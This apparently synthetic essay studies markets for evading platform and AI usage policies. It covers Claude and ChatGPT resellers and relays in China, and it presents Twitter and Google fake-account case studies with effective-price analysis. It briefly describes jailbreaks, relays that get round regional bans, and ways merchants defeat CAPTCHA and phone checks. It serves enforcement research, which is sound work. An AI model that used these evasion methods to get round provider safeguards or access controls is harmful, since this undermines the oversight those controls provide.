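# Markets for Evading AI Usage Policies, and What the History of Platform Enforcement Predicts

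## What is sold, and how to tell whether enforcement worked

An evasion service is anything sold to help a buyer get round the rules or access controls of an online platform or AI provider. Social media companies have faced a trade in such services for about fifteen years. Sellers offer accounts registered in bulk, hijacked accounts, codes that pass phone checks, and followers and likes by the thousand. A newer trade helps people get round AI companies' usage policies, which set who may use a model, from where and for what. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who openly advertise access to Claude and ChatGPT, American models whose makers ban their use in China. An occupant of an ordinary office building there told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business (*How China's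 Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

Researchers have tracked the older trade's prices for years and watched what its sellers did after each crackdown. That record can help predict what will happen to the market for evading AI rules only where the two trades sell comparable things, and only if the same measure of enforcement fits both.

### Three things a buyer may want

Some buyers have access to a model and want outputs its developer has tried to prevent. They look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. The nearest counterpart on social media is cloaking, in which a seller of counterfeit goods, for example, shows a harmless page to the platform's automated reviewers and the real page to everyone else. Paid likes and followers are a looser counterpart, since the buyer wants the platform's ranking system to promote something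 it otherwise wouldn't.

Other buyers want forbidden access, because they live in a blocked country or because the provider has banned them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, disallows sales in regions it does not support, and that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns that anyone who uses or resells its service from an unsupported country may lose their account. Spammers suspended from social media platforms have the same need, and have to buy a new account or pay someone to get the old one back. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examined nearly 98,000 discussion threads about AI on cybercrime forums and found users asking for help with chatbot bans much as an earlier generation had asked about social media bans.

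Other buyers want cheap access. They could often sign up legitimately but would rather not pay full price, so they buy a stolen account, a share of somebody else's subscription, or access that a seller has pieced together from free trials. The comparison with social media is inexact because accounts there are free, and a hijacked one instead saves a spammer the work of building an audience that trusts it. Paid streaming is a better match. In a 2018 release, *First large-scale market analysis of underground cybercrime economy*, Delft University of Technology put sales in a category that included hacked Netflix and Spotify accounts at about $7 million on anonymous marketplaces between 2011 and 2017.

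Demand for cheap AI is growing fast. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) found 513 open-source projects that take the free use AI companies offer through their websites or apps and repackage it for other software. Developers created 93 percent of them in 2026. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could check, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved. In a related case, strangers used a restaurant chain's customer-service chatbot for programming work. The 513 projects are mostly evidence of demand, since their developers publish the code openly, and counting them doesn't measure sales.

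One product can meet two of these wants at once. A relay is a server that passes many customers' requests to an AI provider through accounts the operator controls. It gives customers in China forbidden access, often at a steep discount. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) reports prices as low as 10 percent of Anthropic's own. The two wants are still worth separating because they respond to different remedies. If Anthropic opened its service to China, demand for forbidden access there would vanish, but demand for discounts would remain. A price cut would mostly reduce demand for discounts, and neither change would address jailbreaks.

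### Why sellers specialise

Few people who abuse a platform do all the work themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) surveys a decade of research on the underground economy and gives the example of a spammer who wants to sell replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys accounts from a merchant who registers them in bulk, in breach of the platform's rules. The merchant pays one supplier for proxies, which hide that the sign-ups all come from the same place. A second supplier provides people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to stop automated registration, and a third answers text-message checks with foreign SIM cards. Separate firms provide the domain and hosting for the website the spammer links to. A sales organisation takes the order, charges the customer's card and arranges delivery from the manufacturer.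 The spammer receives a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent in the spam trade.

This division of labour exists mostly for ordinary economic reasons. Suppliers who do one job for many customers do it more cheaply, and they compete with each other. Wage gaps between countries also matter. Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that even the busiest CAPTCHA solvers earned as little as $47 a month. Specialising also spreads risk, because the spammer holds no stock and the sales organisation pays spammers only when they bring in customers.

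Thomas and colleagues are most interested in the dependence this creates. They separate profit centres, where money enters from outside (the handbag buyer's card payment), from support centres, which make money by selling inputs to other criminals. A scheme that seems hopeless to fight as a whole may depend on a chokepoint, a hard-to-replace input that many sellers need and few suppliers provide.

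Qian describes a similar chain for Claude in China and draws nearly the opposite lesson. Account merchants, text-message services, card suppliers and engineers who study Anthropic's software supply the relay, and resellers and ordinary developers buy from it. "Almost no one operates the full chain," she writes, and she concludes that the trade is resilient because if Anthropic shuts out one operator, the suppliers and customers remain for the next. The two views are compatible, because specialisation protects a trade where suppliers are easy to replace but leaves it vulnerable where substitutes are scarce. Each case therefore requires finding out how many suppliers can provide the input that enforcement removed.

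A more basic reason not to read too much into visible specialists comes from Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, which examined the chat channels where criminals of the 2000s advertised stolen card numbers and argued that the serious money was made elsewhere. Cheats were so common on those channels that anyone with reliable partners had good reason to leave and deal privately. On this account, an open market full of specialists is the bottom tier, populated by newcomers, people with goods they cannot turn into cash, and swindlers. Thomas and colleagues partly concede this. They leave open how much criminals actually buy the services on offer, and they caution that researchers see little of those who avoid forums. Evidence from open markets is probably a better guide to amateurs than to organised groups.

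### List price and effective price

If merchants must pay to get past each check, the price of an account reflects what the checks cost them. As Thomas and colleagues write, "Technical protections against automated account creation are in truth financial barriers." Solving a thousand CAPTCHAs cost a merchant a dollar or two, while passing a thousand text-message checks, which verify a phone number, cost about $200. Account prices differed accordingly. A thousand Twitter accounts sold for $1 to $20, and a thousand phone-verified Facebook accounts sold for $80 to $400. When Google began to demand phone verification, the price of its accounts rose from roughly $30 per thousand to $500, then fell when merchants found easier ways to get foreign SIM cards.

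All of these are list prices, the prices that sellers advertise. A buyer cares about the cost of something that works, and for that the better measure is the effective price:

effective price = list price ÷ share of purchased units that work

Suppose a merchant sells accounts at 10 cents each and 80 percent of them work, so each working account costs the buyer 12.5 cents. The platform then improves its detection, and only 20 percent of the accounts survive long enough to use, but the merchant still advertises them at 10 cents. Each working account now costs 50 cents, four times as much as before. Anyone who tracked only the advertised price would conclude that enforcement had achieved nothing.

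The measure needs to specify how long an account must work, since an account may pass a login test on delivery and stop working by evening. It also may not reflect quality, since a relay's operator may quietly send requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose.

A bigger problem is that many advertised prices are not for real products. Thomas and colleagues found CAPTCHA sellers asking $20 for what the main suppliers sold at $1 or $2. Herley and Florêncio treat fraud among criminals as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a stolen card number sells for $3.50 and would yield $35 if genuine. If buyers insist on doubling their money on average, that price implies that 80 percent of the cards on sale are worthless. In the terms used here, the share that works is 20 percent and the effective price is $17.50, five times the list price. The 80 percent follows from their assumptions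 and had not been measured, and they note that none of the studies they reviewed had confirmed a completed sale. Some direct evidence does point the same way. In one study they cite, 22 percent of the card numbers posted on a channel failed the arithmetic check that any real card number passes.

When a seller guarantees accounts and replaces dead ones free of charge, the buyer's real cost falls back towards the list price, and the formula overstates the damage, although the buyer still faces some delay and annoyance. The seller bears the cost of enforcement and may pass it on by raising the list price. Herley and Florêncio name warranties among the usual cures for a market full of bad goods, but a warranty needs someone to enforce it, and buyers on the chat channels had no way to get a refund. Later forums may have done better. Campobasso, Rădulescu and Brons (2023) found that successful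 criminal forum markets resemble one another more than they resemble other forum markets, which suggests that this kind of trade depends on particular features. AI buyers do not always get such protection. *Код вне доступа* (Anton Bely, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reported that Russians were overpaying for fake Claude accounts with no assurance that they could use the model.

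### Four tests

Four questions apply to every case of enforcement, on social media or in AI: did the effective price rise, did volume fall, how long did the effect last, and where did the activity go? These questions are adapted from the measures that Thomas and colleagues recommend: revenue, the price of inputs, how quickly sellers can replace what they lose, and how long a purchased good stays useful.

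Price has to be read alongside sales volume, because demand also affects price. If accounts become more expensive and fewer are sold, enforcement has probably reduced supply. If price and sales both rise, demand has more likely grown. Falling sales at a steady price suggest that buyers have lost interest or gone elsewhere. There is some evidence that high prices limit abuse. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market for software exploits, found that high prices hinder the exploits' use at scale.

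Volume is the harder of the two to measure because adverts, though easy to count, are a poor guide to sales. Herley and Florêncio cite a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and made 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total.

In three older cases, the targets of enforcement took between two weeks and five months to recover, so a measurement taken in the first week would have made all three efforts look successful. In 2008 other networks cut off McColo, a hosting company tied to some of the largest botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Spam fell by more than 35 percent, and spammers took five months to move their control servers to other hosts. The operators of another botnet, MegaD, were back to normal within a month of its takedown. Thomas and colleagues report that after Twitter disabled several million fake accounts held by merchants, the merchants were selling again in two weeks.

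### Where the activity goes

Displacement occurs when sellers or buyers move to another method, supplier, platform or place after enforcement. Counterfeiters changed method when luxury brands began seizing their web domains, by stockpiling new domains and rotating through them. Criminals who had rented the Blackhole exploit kit, software for infecting web visitors' computers, had to change supplier after Russian police arrested its alleged author in 2013, and several rival kits appeared. Hughes and colleagues observed that forum users frustrated with jailbreaks for the main chatbots turned to models they could run on their own computers, which was in effect a change of platform. A change of place online might mean registering accounts through servers or phone numbers in another country.

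The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* uses "displacement" only for offenders who adapt, and "replacement" for newcomers who take the place of those arrested. The rise of rival exploit kits involved both, since existing buyers switched to them and new sellers arrived to serve those buyers.

Studies of ordinary crime suggest that displacement does not always cancel the gain from enforcement. Thomas and colleagues come close to saying that it does when they write that deterrence only forces offenders and markets to change their behaviour. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations, which checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26 percent of those checks. In 27 percent, crime that the measure had not targeted also fell. Where crime did move to another area, the amount that moved was usually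 smaller than the amount prevented.

How far this carries over to evasion services is uncertain. According to the same review, displacement is more likely when offenders are motivated by money, are familiar with alternatives, and have other opportunities nearby. Professional account merchants meet all three conditions, and online they can find a new opportunity within minutes. A student who wanted a cheap chatbot subscription is more like a casual shoplifter who gives up when the local shop improves its security. It seems reasonable to expect sellers to move and some of their customers to quit. Measured displacement may also be low because offenders move to places where nobody collects data, such as private chat groups.

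Criminologists call displacement benign when it leaves things better than before, as when a measure prevents 100 offences in one place and causes 50 in another. It is malign when the new activity does more harm than the old. The move from jailbreaks to downloaded models is hard to classify. Hughes and colleagues report that the models people can run at home are slower and generally much less useful, so users lose capability when they switch. But the AI company can no longer see what they ask or suspend them for it.

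## Bulk Twitter accounts and the 2013 mass suspension

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, tracked 27 merchants of fake Twitter accounts from June 2012 to April 2013. Ten of the merchants ran their own websites, five advertised on forums, and twelve took orders through freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr. The researchers had been buying from the merchants for ten months when Twitter disabled several million of the accounts the merchants had made, and they continued buying afterwards.

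The researchers had Twitter's permission, and two of the five held positions at the company. They could therefore see where and how a merchant had registered each account, which ordinary buyers can't. They couldn't get permission from the other companies whose accounts the merchants sold, so the study covers Twitter alone.

Merchants filled 140 of the 144 orders, most of them for a thousand accounts at a time. Including replacements for faulty accounts, the researchers received 121,027 accounts, at a total cost of a little over $5,000 according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2013). Herley and Florêncio had complained that no study of stolen card numbers could confirm a single completed sale. The 140 completed sales here suggest that not every open criminal market is mostly swindlers. The sample somewhat overstates the merchants' reliability, since the researchers began with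 a test purchase and returned only to merchants whose accounts were genuine.

An account cost between $0.01 and $0.20, with a median of $0.04. (The later survey by Thomas and colleagues gives $1 to $20 per thousand, apparently by mistake, because the original prices are per hundred.) Seventy percent of orders arrived within a day and 90 percent within three. Individual merchants rarely raised their prices and never by more than three cents, though that is a large increase relative to the median price. Thomas and colleagues took the steady prices and quick delivery as signs that Twitter was putting very little pressure on the merchants.

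To estimate revenue, they treated an account as sold once it had tweeted or followed someone, then applied the lowest and highest prices its merchant had charged. That gave a total of $127,000 to $459,000 over a year for the 27 merchants, or about $5,000 to $17,000 each on average. (Kurt Thomas gives the same range in his doctoral thesis, *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (2013), but for a period of ten months.) Many of the merchants also sold Facebook, Google, Hotmail and Yahoo accounts, so their full income was probably higher. Although these were small businesses, in a typical month they had registered 10 to 20 percent of the accounts Twitter later suspended for spam, and at the peak 60 percent.

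### What goes into a four-cent account

Merchants paid to get around Twitter's three main defences against bulk registration. Twitter limited sign-ups from any one internet address, asked new users to confirm an email address, and required a CAPTCHA when several registrations came from the same internet address.

Internet addresses were the hardest input for merchants to obtain. The accounts came from 164 countries, and 79 percent had an address unique within the sample. India, the most common origin, accounted for only 8.5 percent. Thomas and colleagues inferred that merchants owned or rented access to thousands of hijacked computers. Damon McCoy, a co-author, told Krebs on Security that the leading countries were places where criminals could buy control of infected machines cheaply.

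To estimate how many addresses a merchant had, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count fish. They took a batch of accounts that one merchant had registered within 24 hours, split it into an earlier and a later half, and checked how many addresses turned up in both:

estimated pool = (m + 1)(c + 1) ÷ (r + 1) − 1

Here m is the number of addresses in the first half, c the number in the second, and r the number that appear in both. If each half contains 500 addresses and only 10 appear in both, the merchant probably has about 22,800. If 100 appear in both, the estimate falls to about 2,500. The largest merchant had an estimated 22,000 addresses in a single day, plus or minus 5,000, and the tenth largest had about 4,400. The method assumes that merchants pick addresses more or less at random, so it would overestimate the number held by a merchant who deliberately avoided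 reusing them.

Email addresses were much easier to get. Merchants had confirmed 77 percent of the accounts by email, mostly with Hotmail addresses that cost about half a cent each. Hotmail's weak sign-up checks thus made it easier to create fake Twitter accounts. Confirmation still seems to have raised the price, since confirmed accounts cost an average of $47 per thousand and unconfirmed ones $30. That gap is about three times the cost of the email addresses, and the paper suggests that the rest reflects the trouble of answering the confirmation messages. It could also reflect differences between merchants, because nobody compared otherwise identical accounts.

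Some merchants then sold the same email addresses a second time, at a discount of about 20 percent. Fewer than half of the Twitter accounts came with the login for their email address. The paper suggested that Twitter could exploit this by asking suspicious accounts to confirm their email again, since most buyers would be unable to reply. Merchants could respond by including the email login with each account, but they would lose the income from reselling the addresses.

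The CAPTCHA had the least effect on the price of accounts. Merchants had to solve one for only 35 percent of the accounts, because a new internet address did not trigger the check. When it did appear, 92 percent of their attempts failed, but they kept trying until they had enough accounts. The median success rate was 7 percent, below the 18 to 30 percent that earlier research had found for CAPTCHA-solving software, and the study could not explain the difference.

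### How CAPTCHA solving became cheap

CAPTCHAs had once been a more serious obstacle. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the firms that solve them for a fee, both as customers and as registered workers. Most of these firms used people rather than software. A customer's program sent in the image, a worker in a low-wage country typed the answer, and the program received it in a median of 14 seconds.

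In 2007, adverts on a freelance site offered workers as much as $10 for every thousand CAPTCHAs. A typical offer was $1.50 by mid-2008 and $1 by mid-2009. In 2010 the usual rate was $0.75, a fall of more than 90 percent in three years, and some workers earned as little as $0.50. Customers' prices also fell, to a dollar or two per thousand. The wage figures are approximate, taken from a quick look through old adverts, but the decline is clear enough. The work required only an internet connection and no skill, so recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Jobseekers on the freelance forums greatly outnumbered recruiters.

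Websites did make it uneconomical to solve CAPTCHAs with software, which is expensive to write and becomes useless when a website changes the puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues gave the example of a solver that costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30 percent of its answers right. At a wage of $0.50 per thousand correct answers, the same $10,000 would pay people for 20 million of them. The software would therefore need more than 65 million attempts to pay for itself, and the website would probably notice and change the puzzle long before that. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and found it "a big waste of time."

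Human workers adapted much faster. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a new CAPTCHA on one of its sites that asked people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs. Within about five weeks a solving service was offering to solve it for $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. The service took 39 seconds over each and got slightly under half of them right, so the cost per correct answer rose by more than the list price. Motoyama and colleagues also used an effective price to compare services, counting only answers that were both correct and on time.

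By the time of the Twitter study, CAPTCHAs had become a minor expense for merchants, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of a cent on an account that sold for four cents. Motoyama and colleagues argued that a website should judge a CAPTCHA by how much it reduces an abuser's profit, and they did not conclude that CAPTCHAs were useless. Using another team's estimate that a spam email brings in about $0.00001, they calculated that a new email account had to survive long enough to send about 100 messages to cover a CAPTCHA that cost a tenth of a cent. They warned that the revenue estimate was rough, but the reasoning applies to any barrier that has a market price.

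### Stock on the shelf, and cheating

Most merchants registered accounts well before they had a buyer. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's typical account was 323 days old. Others registered accounts only after receiving an order and could still deliver a large batch within a day.

Merchants advertised older accounts as "pre-aged" and treated age as a mark of quality, but the researchers told Krebs on Security that they had found little correlation between an account's age and how long it survived after purchase. Buyers may therefore have been paying for protection that age did not provide. In theory, an older account should let a spammer get away with more, because platforms are quick to disable a new account that behaves oddly but want much stronger evidence before they disable an old one, which is more likely to belong to a real person.

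Sellers could safely stockpile accounts because Twitter then looked mostly for signs of abuse, such as spam links or a burst of new follows, and unused accounts showed neither. Twitter eventually suspended only 8 percent of the accounts the researchers bought and left idle. Twitter caught 57 percent of the accounts from Fiverr sellers, who did little to hide that the accounts were connected, but only 5 percent of those from merchants with their own websites.

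Some merchants also cheated their buyers. Eight tried to sell the researchers a total of 3,317 duplicates, and one offered them the same thousand accounts three times. Merchants also resold 6 percent of the purchased accounts, typically within five days. The researchers had deliberately left the passwords unchanged and could detect the resales from Twitter's login records. A buyer who changed the passwords immediately would have prevented most of these resales.

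Resale rates varied widely around the 6 percent average. Four merchants resold nearly everything the researchers bought from them, about 2,700 accounts in all, while several of the largest suppliers resold 4 percent or less. A merchant with regular customers has a reputation to protect, and the researchers ordered every two weeks. This looks more like an ordinary market with a few dishonest merchants than the market Herley and Florêncio described, in which cheats drive out honest traders.

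### Finding the merchants' stock

Thomas and colleagues looked for other accounts created by the same software as the ones they had bought. A program that creates thousands of accounts tends to follow a pattern. It might build every username from a first name, a surname and a single digit, and pair it with an email address made of a random string at the same provider. Real people's details can fit the same pattern, so the researchers also checked how quickly the sign-up form had been completed, what kind of browser the new user appeared to have, and which of the usual first steps on the site the user had skipped. They counted an account only if it fit a merchant's whole profile.

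The researchers ran these profiles over every Twitter account registered in the previous year and found several million matches. Twitter had by then suspended only 40 percent of them, according to Thomas's thesis. Almost every match was fraudulent in the random samples the researchers checked by hand. The profiles also matched 95 percent of the accounts they had bought.

The matches also indicated that the 27 merchants were not all independent producers. Several changed their registration patterns at the same time, around October and again around January, and a profile built from one merchant's accounts often matched another's. One freelance seller's accounts matched the patterns of nine other merchants. Either the merchants were using the same software, whose author had released an update, or some of them were reselling accounts that others had made. In both cases, one good profile could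 expose several sellers at once.

### The purge and the two weeks after it

Twitter first suspended batches of ten thousand and a hundred thousand accounts, watched for complaints, and then suspended the rest. Only 0.08 percent of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged that 93 percent of those requests came from fraudulent accounts. That leaves about 6 apparent mistakes per 100,000 suspensions. The true number is likely somewhat higher, because a real person who had stopped using Twitter might never have noticed or appealed.

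The researchers estimate that the purge removed 95 percent of the 27 merchants' fraudulent accounts. This figure is the share of the accounts the researchers bought that the profiles had caught, so it applies to the merchants' whole stock only if those accounts were typical of it.

Immediately after the mass suspension, the researchers placed 16 new orders with the ten merchants they believed held the most stock. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90 percent were already suspended. One website announced that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. When asked for replacements, one merchant replied, "All of the stock got suspended," and added that the same thing had happened to every seller. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879 accounts, and 54 percent of those were already suspended when they arrived.

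List prices hardly moved. The effective price did, as the sums show if each account still cost the median $0.04:

| Time of purchase | Accounts bought | Working on arrival | Cost per working account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the purge | 14,067 | 10% | $0.40 |
| Two weeks later | 6,879 | 46% | about $0.09 |

Before the purge nearly every account worked, so a buyer paid little more than the list price for each working one. The purge multiplied that cost by ten. Merchants were back in business within two weeks, but more than half of the accounts they were selling didn't work, so a working account still cost about twice what it had before the purge. The researchers report no later purchases, so nobody knows when, or whether, the share of working accounts returned to its old level.

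Replacement guarantees could lower these figures. Merchants commonly offered 48 hours of support, during which a buyer could exchange faulty accounts, clearly including any that did not work on delivery. Full replacement would bring the buyer's cost back to $0.04, but a merchant that had just lost most of its stock would have few working accounts to send. Suppose it replaces each dead account once, from the same stock, 90 percent of which is dead. Out of 100 accounts, the buyer gets 10 that work at first and 9 more from the 90 replacements, so each working account costs about $0.21. Two weeks later, the same one-time exchange would bring the cost to a little under $0.06.

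The real figure just after the purge was therefore between $0.04 and $0.40, and probably towards the upper end for anyone who needed accounts that day. Thomas and colleagues quote the one merchant's reply but don't say how many replacements they eventually received. The guarantee protected buyers well against an occasional bad batch but not against a purge on this scale, which hit every merchant's stock on the same day.

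A price of $0.40 would deter spammers who expected to earn less than that from an account, but the study did not measure earnings. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate for email spam that offers a rough guide. If each message earns $0.00001, a $0.04 account has to send 4,000 messages to break even, and a $0.40 account has to send 40,000. Twitter spam may have paid better or worse than email, but a tenfold price increase would probably have shut out spammers whose accounts were short-lived and left the more efficient ones in business, at least until the price fell again.

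There is no measurement of where the activity went or how many Twitter accounts the merchants sold after the purge. The researchers did not follow the merchants' customers. Many of the merchants could have switched to selling Facebook or Google accounts while they rebuilt, but the study didn't track those sales. On the four tests, the evidence is good for price, limited to two weeks for duration, and missing for volume and displacement.

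### Why one purge was not enough

The mass suspension worked because merchants kept a stock of registered accounts, which Twitter could suspend before they were sold. It didn't affect the hijacked computers, email suppliers or registration software that merchants used to create more. Merchants who sold aged accounts therefore lost more than those who made accounts to order, who lost almost nothing, because nobody can produce a year-old account in two weeks.

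Thomas and colleagues concluded that lasting disruption would also require making registration more expensive and catching fraudulent accounts as they sign up. They suggested, for instance, blocking IP addresses that repeatedly failed CAPTCHAs, and noted that phone-verified accounts on other services sold for far more than Twitter's. When the paper appeared, they were working with Twitter to build their profiles into its live detection system. In the later survey, Thomas and a group that included several of the same colleagues wrote that Twitter "made no changes to prevent new fake registrations" after the purge. If so, the two-week recovery shows how long a purge lasts by itself, but is little evidence of what a purge combined with better sign-up checks could have done.

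Detection at sign-up is also harder than the purge suggests. The researchers designed their profiles to search past registrations, which a merchant can no longer alter, and said the method was not built to stay accurate against sellers trying to evade it. When new accounts fail immediately, a merchant knows that something about them was detected and can experiment until they pass. A purge of old stock gives the merchant much less information, and one merchant said he had no idea what Twitter had done.

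The profiles were already going out of date after two weeks. Vern Paxson, another of the researchers, told Krebs on Security that once merchants caught on, "they change things slightly and our signatures no longer match." Keeping up would mean buying new accounts from them indefinitely, which he called a lot of work. Some merchants might have been easier to track than others. One of the six that the researchers followed longest hardly changed its registration pattern during the study, and two purchases were enough to identify its accounts throughout. Ten months of purchases cost about $5,000, while the merchants took in at least $127,000, so a platform's main expense would have been the staff to place the orders and update the profiles.

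## Phone verification codes, from Google's crackdown to a daily price index

Twitter's purge in 2013 destroyed the merchants' stock of accounts but didn't stop them from making more. Google's crackdown the following winter targeted the phone numbers merchants used to register accounts. Google could require a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, so anyone registering accounts in bulk needed a large supply of numbers.

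*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) followed this trade for ten months. Kurt Thomas and Damon McCoy, who both worked on the Twitter study, wrote it with Dmytro Iatskiv and others, most of them at Google. Their slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, give most of the figures.

By then the other barriers to bulk registration were cheap to get past. People who solved CAPTCHAs charged $0.70 per thousand and got more than 95 percent right. A thousand Yahoo email accounts cost $8, and renting 15,000 to 30,000 internet addresses cost $250 a month. Phone-verified accounts sold for 10 to 100 times as much as unverified ones.

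The researchers tracked the advertised prices of 14 merchants and bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts from seven of them, at $85 to $500 per thousand. Every account worked, and orders arrived within two days. Google then disabled 68 percent of the accounts within a month. A buyer who paid $150 for a thousand accounts and lost them at that rate would have had 320 left, at about 47 cents each instead of 15. According to the slides, price reflected quality, so the gap between list price and effective price was probably larger for cheaper accounts.

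### Free numbers

The price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent over eight months. The paper's abstract describes the fall as market-wide, but the slides show that accounts priced above $150 per thousand stayed at about the same price, so the drop was among cheaper accounts.

To find out why, the researchers examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants had verified 24 percent of them with internet phone numbers, which several apps gave away. Bandwidth.com, an American carrier that supplies such numbers, alone accounted for about 20 percent, and its share was far higher at the peak. Between October and January, merchants verified 60 to 80 percent of all the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled by chaining together free services, including Google's own calling service, Google Voice. One solved CAPTCHA produced one phone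 number, that number unlocked five more, and each of those verified five Google accounts.

Each CAPTCHA therefore yielded 25 accounts. At $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, the phone check cost a merchant about three thousandths of a cent per account. Google had added the check to reinforce CAPTCHAs with a significant extra expense, but merchants were getting past it by paying only for solved CAPTCHAs.

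Other merchants still used real SIM cards. India supplied 22 percent of the numbers in the sample and Indonesia 12 percent. Thomas and colleagues noted that the non-internet numbers came from the same places as human CAPTCHA solvers. SIM cards there sold for $140 to $420 per thousand. On one online marketplace, people with phones offered to receive a code and pass it on for about 20 cents.

At 20 cents a code, a thousand codes cost $200, so a merchant who sold a thousand accounts for $85 could not have been buying a new code for each. Reusing phone numbers made such low prices possible. Google allowed several accounts per number, and fewer than 30 percent of the numbers in the sample were unique. A 14-cent SIM card that verifies five accounts adds less than 3 cents to the cost of each.

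### Limits on carriers

Google could not block every carrier that merchants used. Merchants used more than a thousand carriers, although the top ten accounted for half of the abusive accounts. Blocking carriers would also have shut out legitimate users, who made up between 91 and 99 percent of the people verifying Google accounts through the most abused conventional carriers. Even at Bandwidth.com, 41 percent were legitimate.

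In January 2014 Google therefore introduced narrower rules. It blocked the internet numbers that merchants could get by solving a CAPTCHA, and allowed only one account for each other internet number it knew of and each number from some Indian and Indonesian carriers. Customers of those carriers who wanted one account would not have noticed, but a merchant who had been using a 14-cent SIM card for five accounts now needed a new card for each. The cards alone came to $140 per thousand accounts, well above what the cheapest merchants had been charging.

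Prices returned to their level before merchants discovered the free numbers. In April the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts. Merchants had verified only 12 percent of these with Bandwidth.com numbers, compared with 80 percent before. Some of the rest used numbers from internet phone services that Google had not seen before, and merchants were registering as many accounts on each number as the rules allowed.

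This was plainly displacement, since the merchants changed suppliers and carried on. The new rules also succeeded, because merchants lost their free numbers and had to go back to paying for inputs. A platform that judged the rules only by whether merchants could still deliver accounts would have considered the rules a failure.

Google's success was limited, because prices only returned to their old level. The 12 percent is a share of the researchers' purchases, and the study does not report how many accounts merchants sold before and after, so total sales could have risen or fallen. The effect lasted at least three months, longer than Twitter's merchants needed to restock, but the new internet services in the April batch suggest that some merchants were already looking for the next free source. Thomas and colleagues concluded that phone checks need a reputation system for numbers that is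 finer than one for whole carriers, and that a platform can watch market prices for early warning that a defence is failing.

Google still restricts reuse. Its help page, *Verify your account*, tells users that it limits how many accounts each number can create.

### From finished accounts to single codes

In 2014, buyers usually bought finished accounts. Many now rent a phone number for a few minutes, receive one code and register the account themselves. Trend Micro's *Can You Rely on OTPs?* describes a growing number of online sellers that provide numbers for this purpose. Phone verification is now sold separately, at its own price, and the buyer handles the other steps, including solving the CAPTCHA and supplying an IP address.

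Some websites also offer shared numbers for free and publish every message that arrives on them, so anyone can read a code. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) covered 17,141 of these numbers and about 70 million messages. People use these numbers for privacy as well as fraud. They work poorly for bulk registration because they have often been used up on the popular platforms, and anyone else watching the page can take the code.

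The paid market is large enough to have a price index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analyses a year of data from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which collects daily prices for verification codes on more than 500 platforms in nearly every country. The sellers it tracks run SIM farms, which are banks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive messages on all of them.

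According to the index's *Methodology*, its makers identified seventeen vendors and ranked them by web traffic. The largest had about 44 percent of the group's visits in spring 2023. From the top ten, the makers chose five vendors whose prices and stock a program could read freely. (The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which summarises the *Science* paper, says four are in use at any one time.) The published price is an average weighted by the number of codes each vendor has available.

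| Country, all platforms | Average price of a code | Platform, all countries | Average price of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

In the year to July 2025, the average Japanese code cost about 60 times as much as the average Russian one. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Their explanation gives some support to regulating SIM cards, although a comparison of countries can't separate the effect of the ID rules from that of SIM card prices.

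Anton Dek, the paper's co-lead author, said that one SIM card works on hundreds of platforms, so price differences between them need another explanation. Vendors recover the card's cost from the codes in highest demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and whatever they earn on the others is profit. A code for an obscure service costs almost nothing extra to supply, so its price depends on what buyers will pay, on competition, and on how many numbers the platform rejects.

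Shared cards also inflate the stock figures. Vendors keep millions of codes available for the United States and the United Kingdom. If each card can serve a hundred platforms, a million codes may need only ten thousand cards. The index's makers also suspected that several of the top ten vendors were reselling other vendors' numbers, in which case some of the stock appears more than once.

### Cheap codes that fail

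The Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts with codes from two large providers. One provider's codes worked 21 percent of the time and the other's more than 90 percent. If both charged 10 cents a code, a successful verification would cost about 48 cents with the first and about 11 cents with the second.

Much of the difference comes from the type of number, according to the University of Cambridge. Companies rent virtual numbers to businesses by the thousand. These numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's. Google began to enforce this distinction in 2014, and it now divides the market into a cheap tier that often fails and a more expensive one that mostly works.

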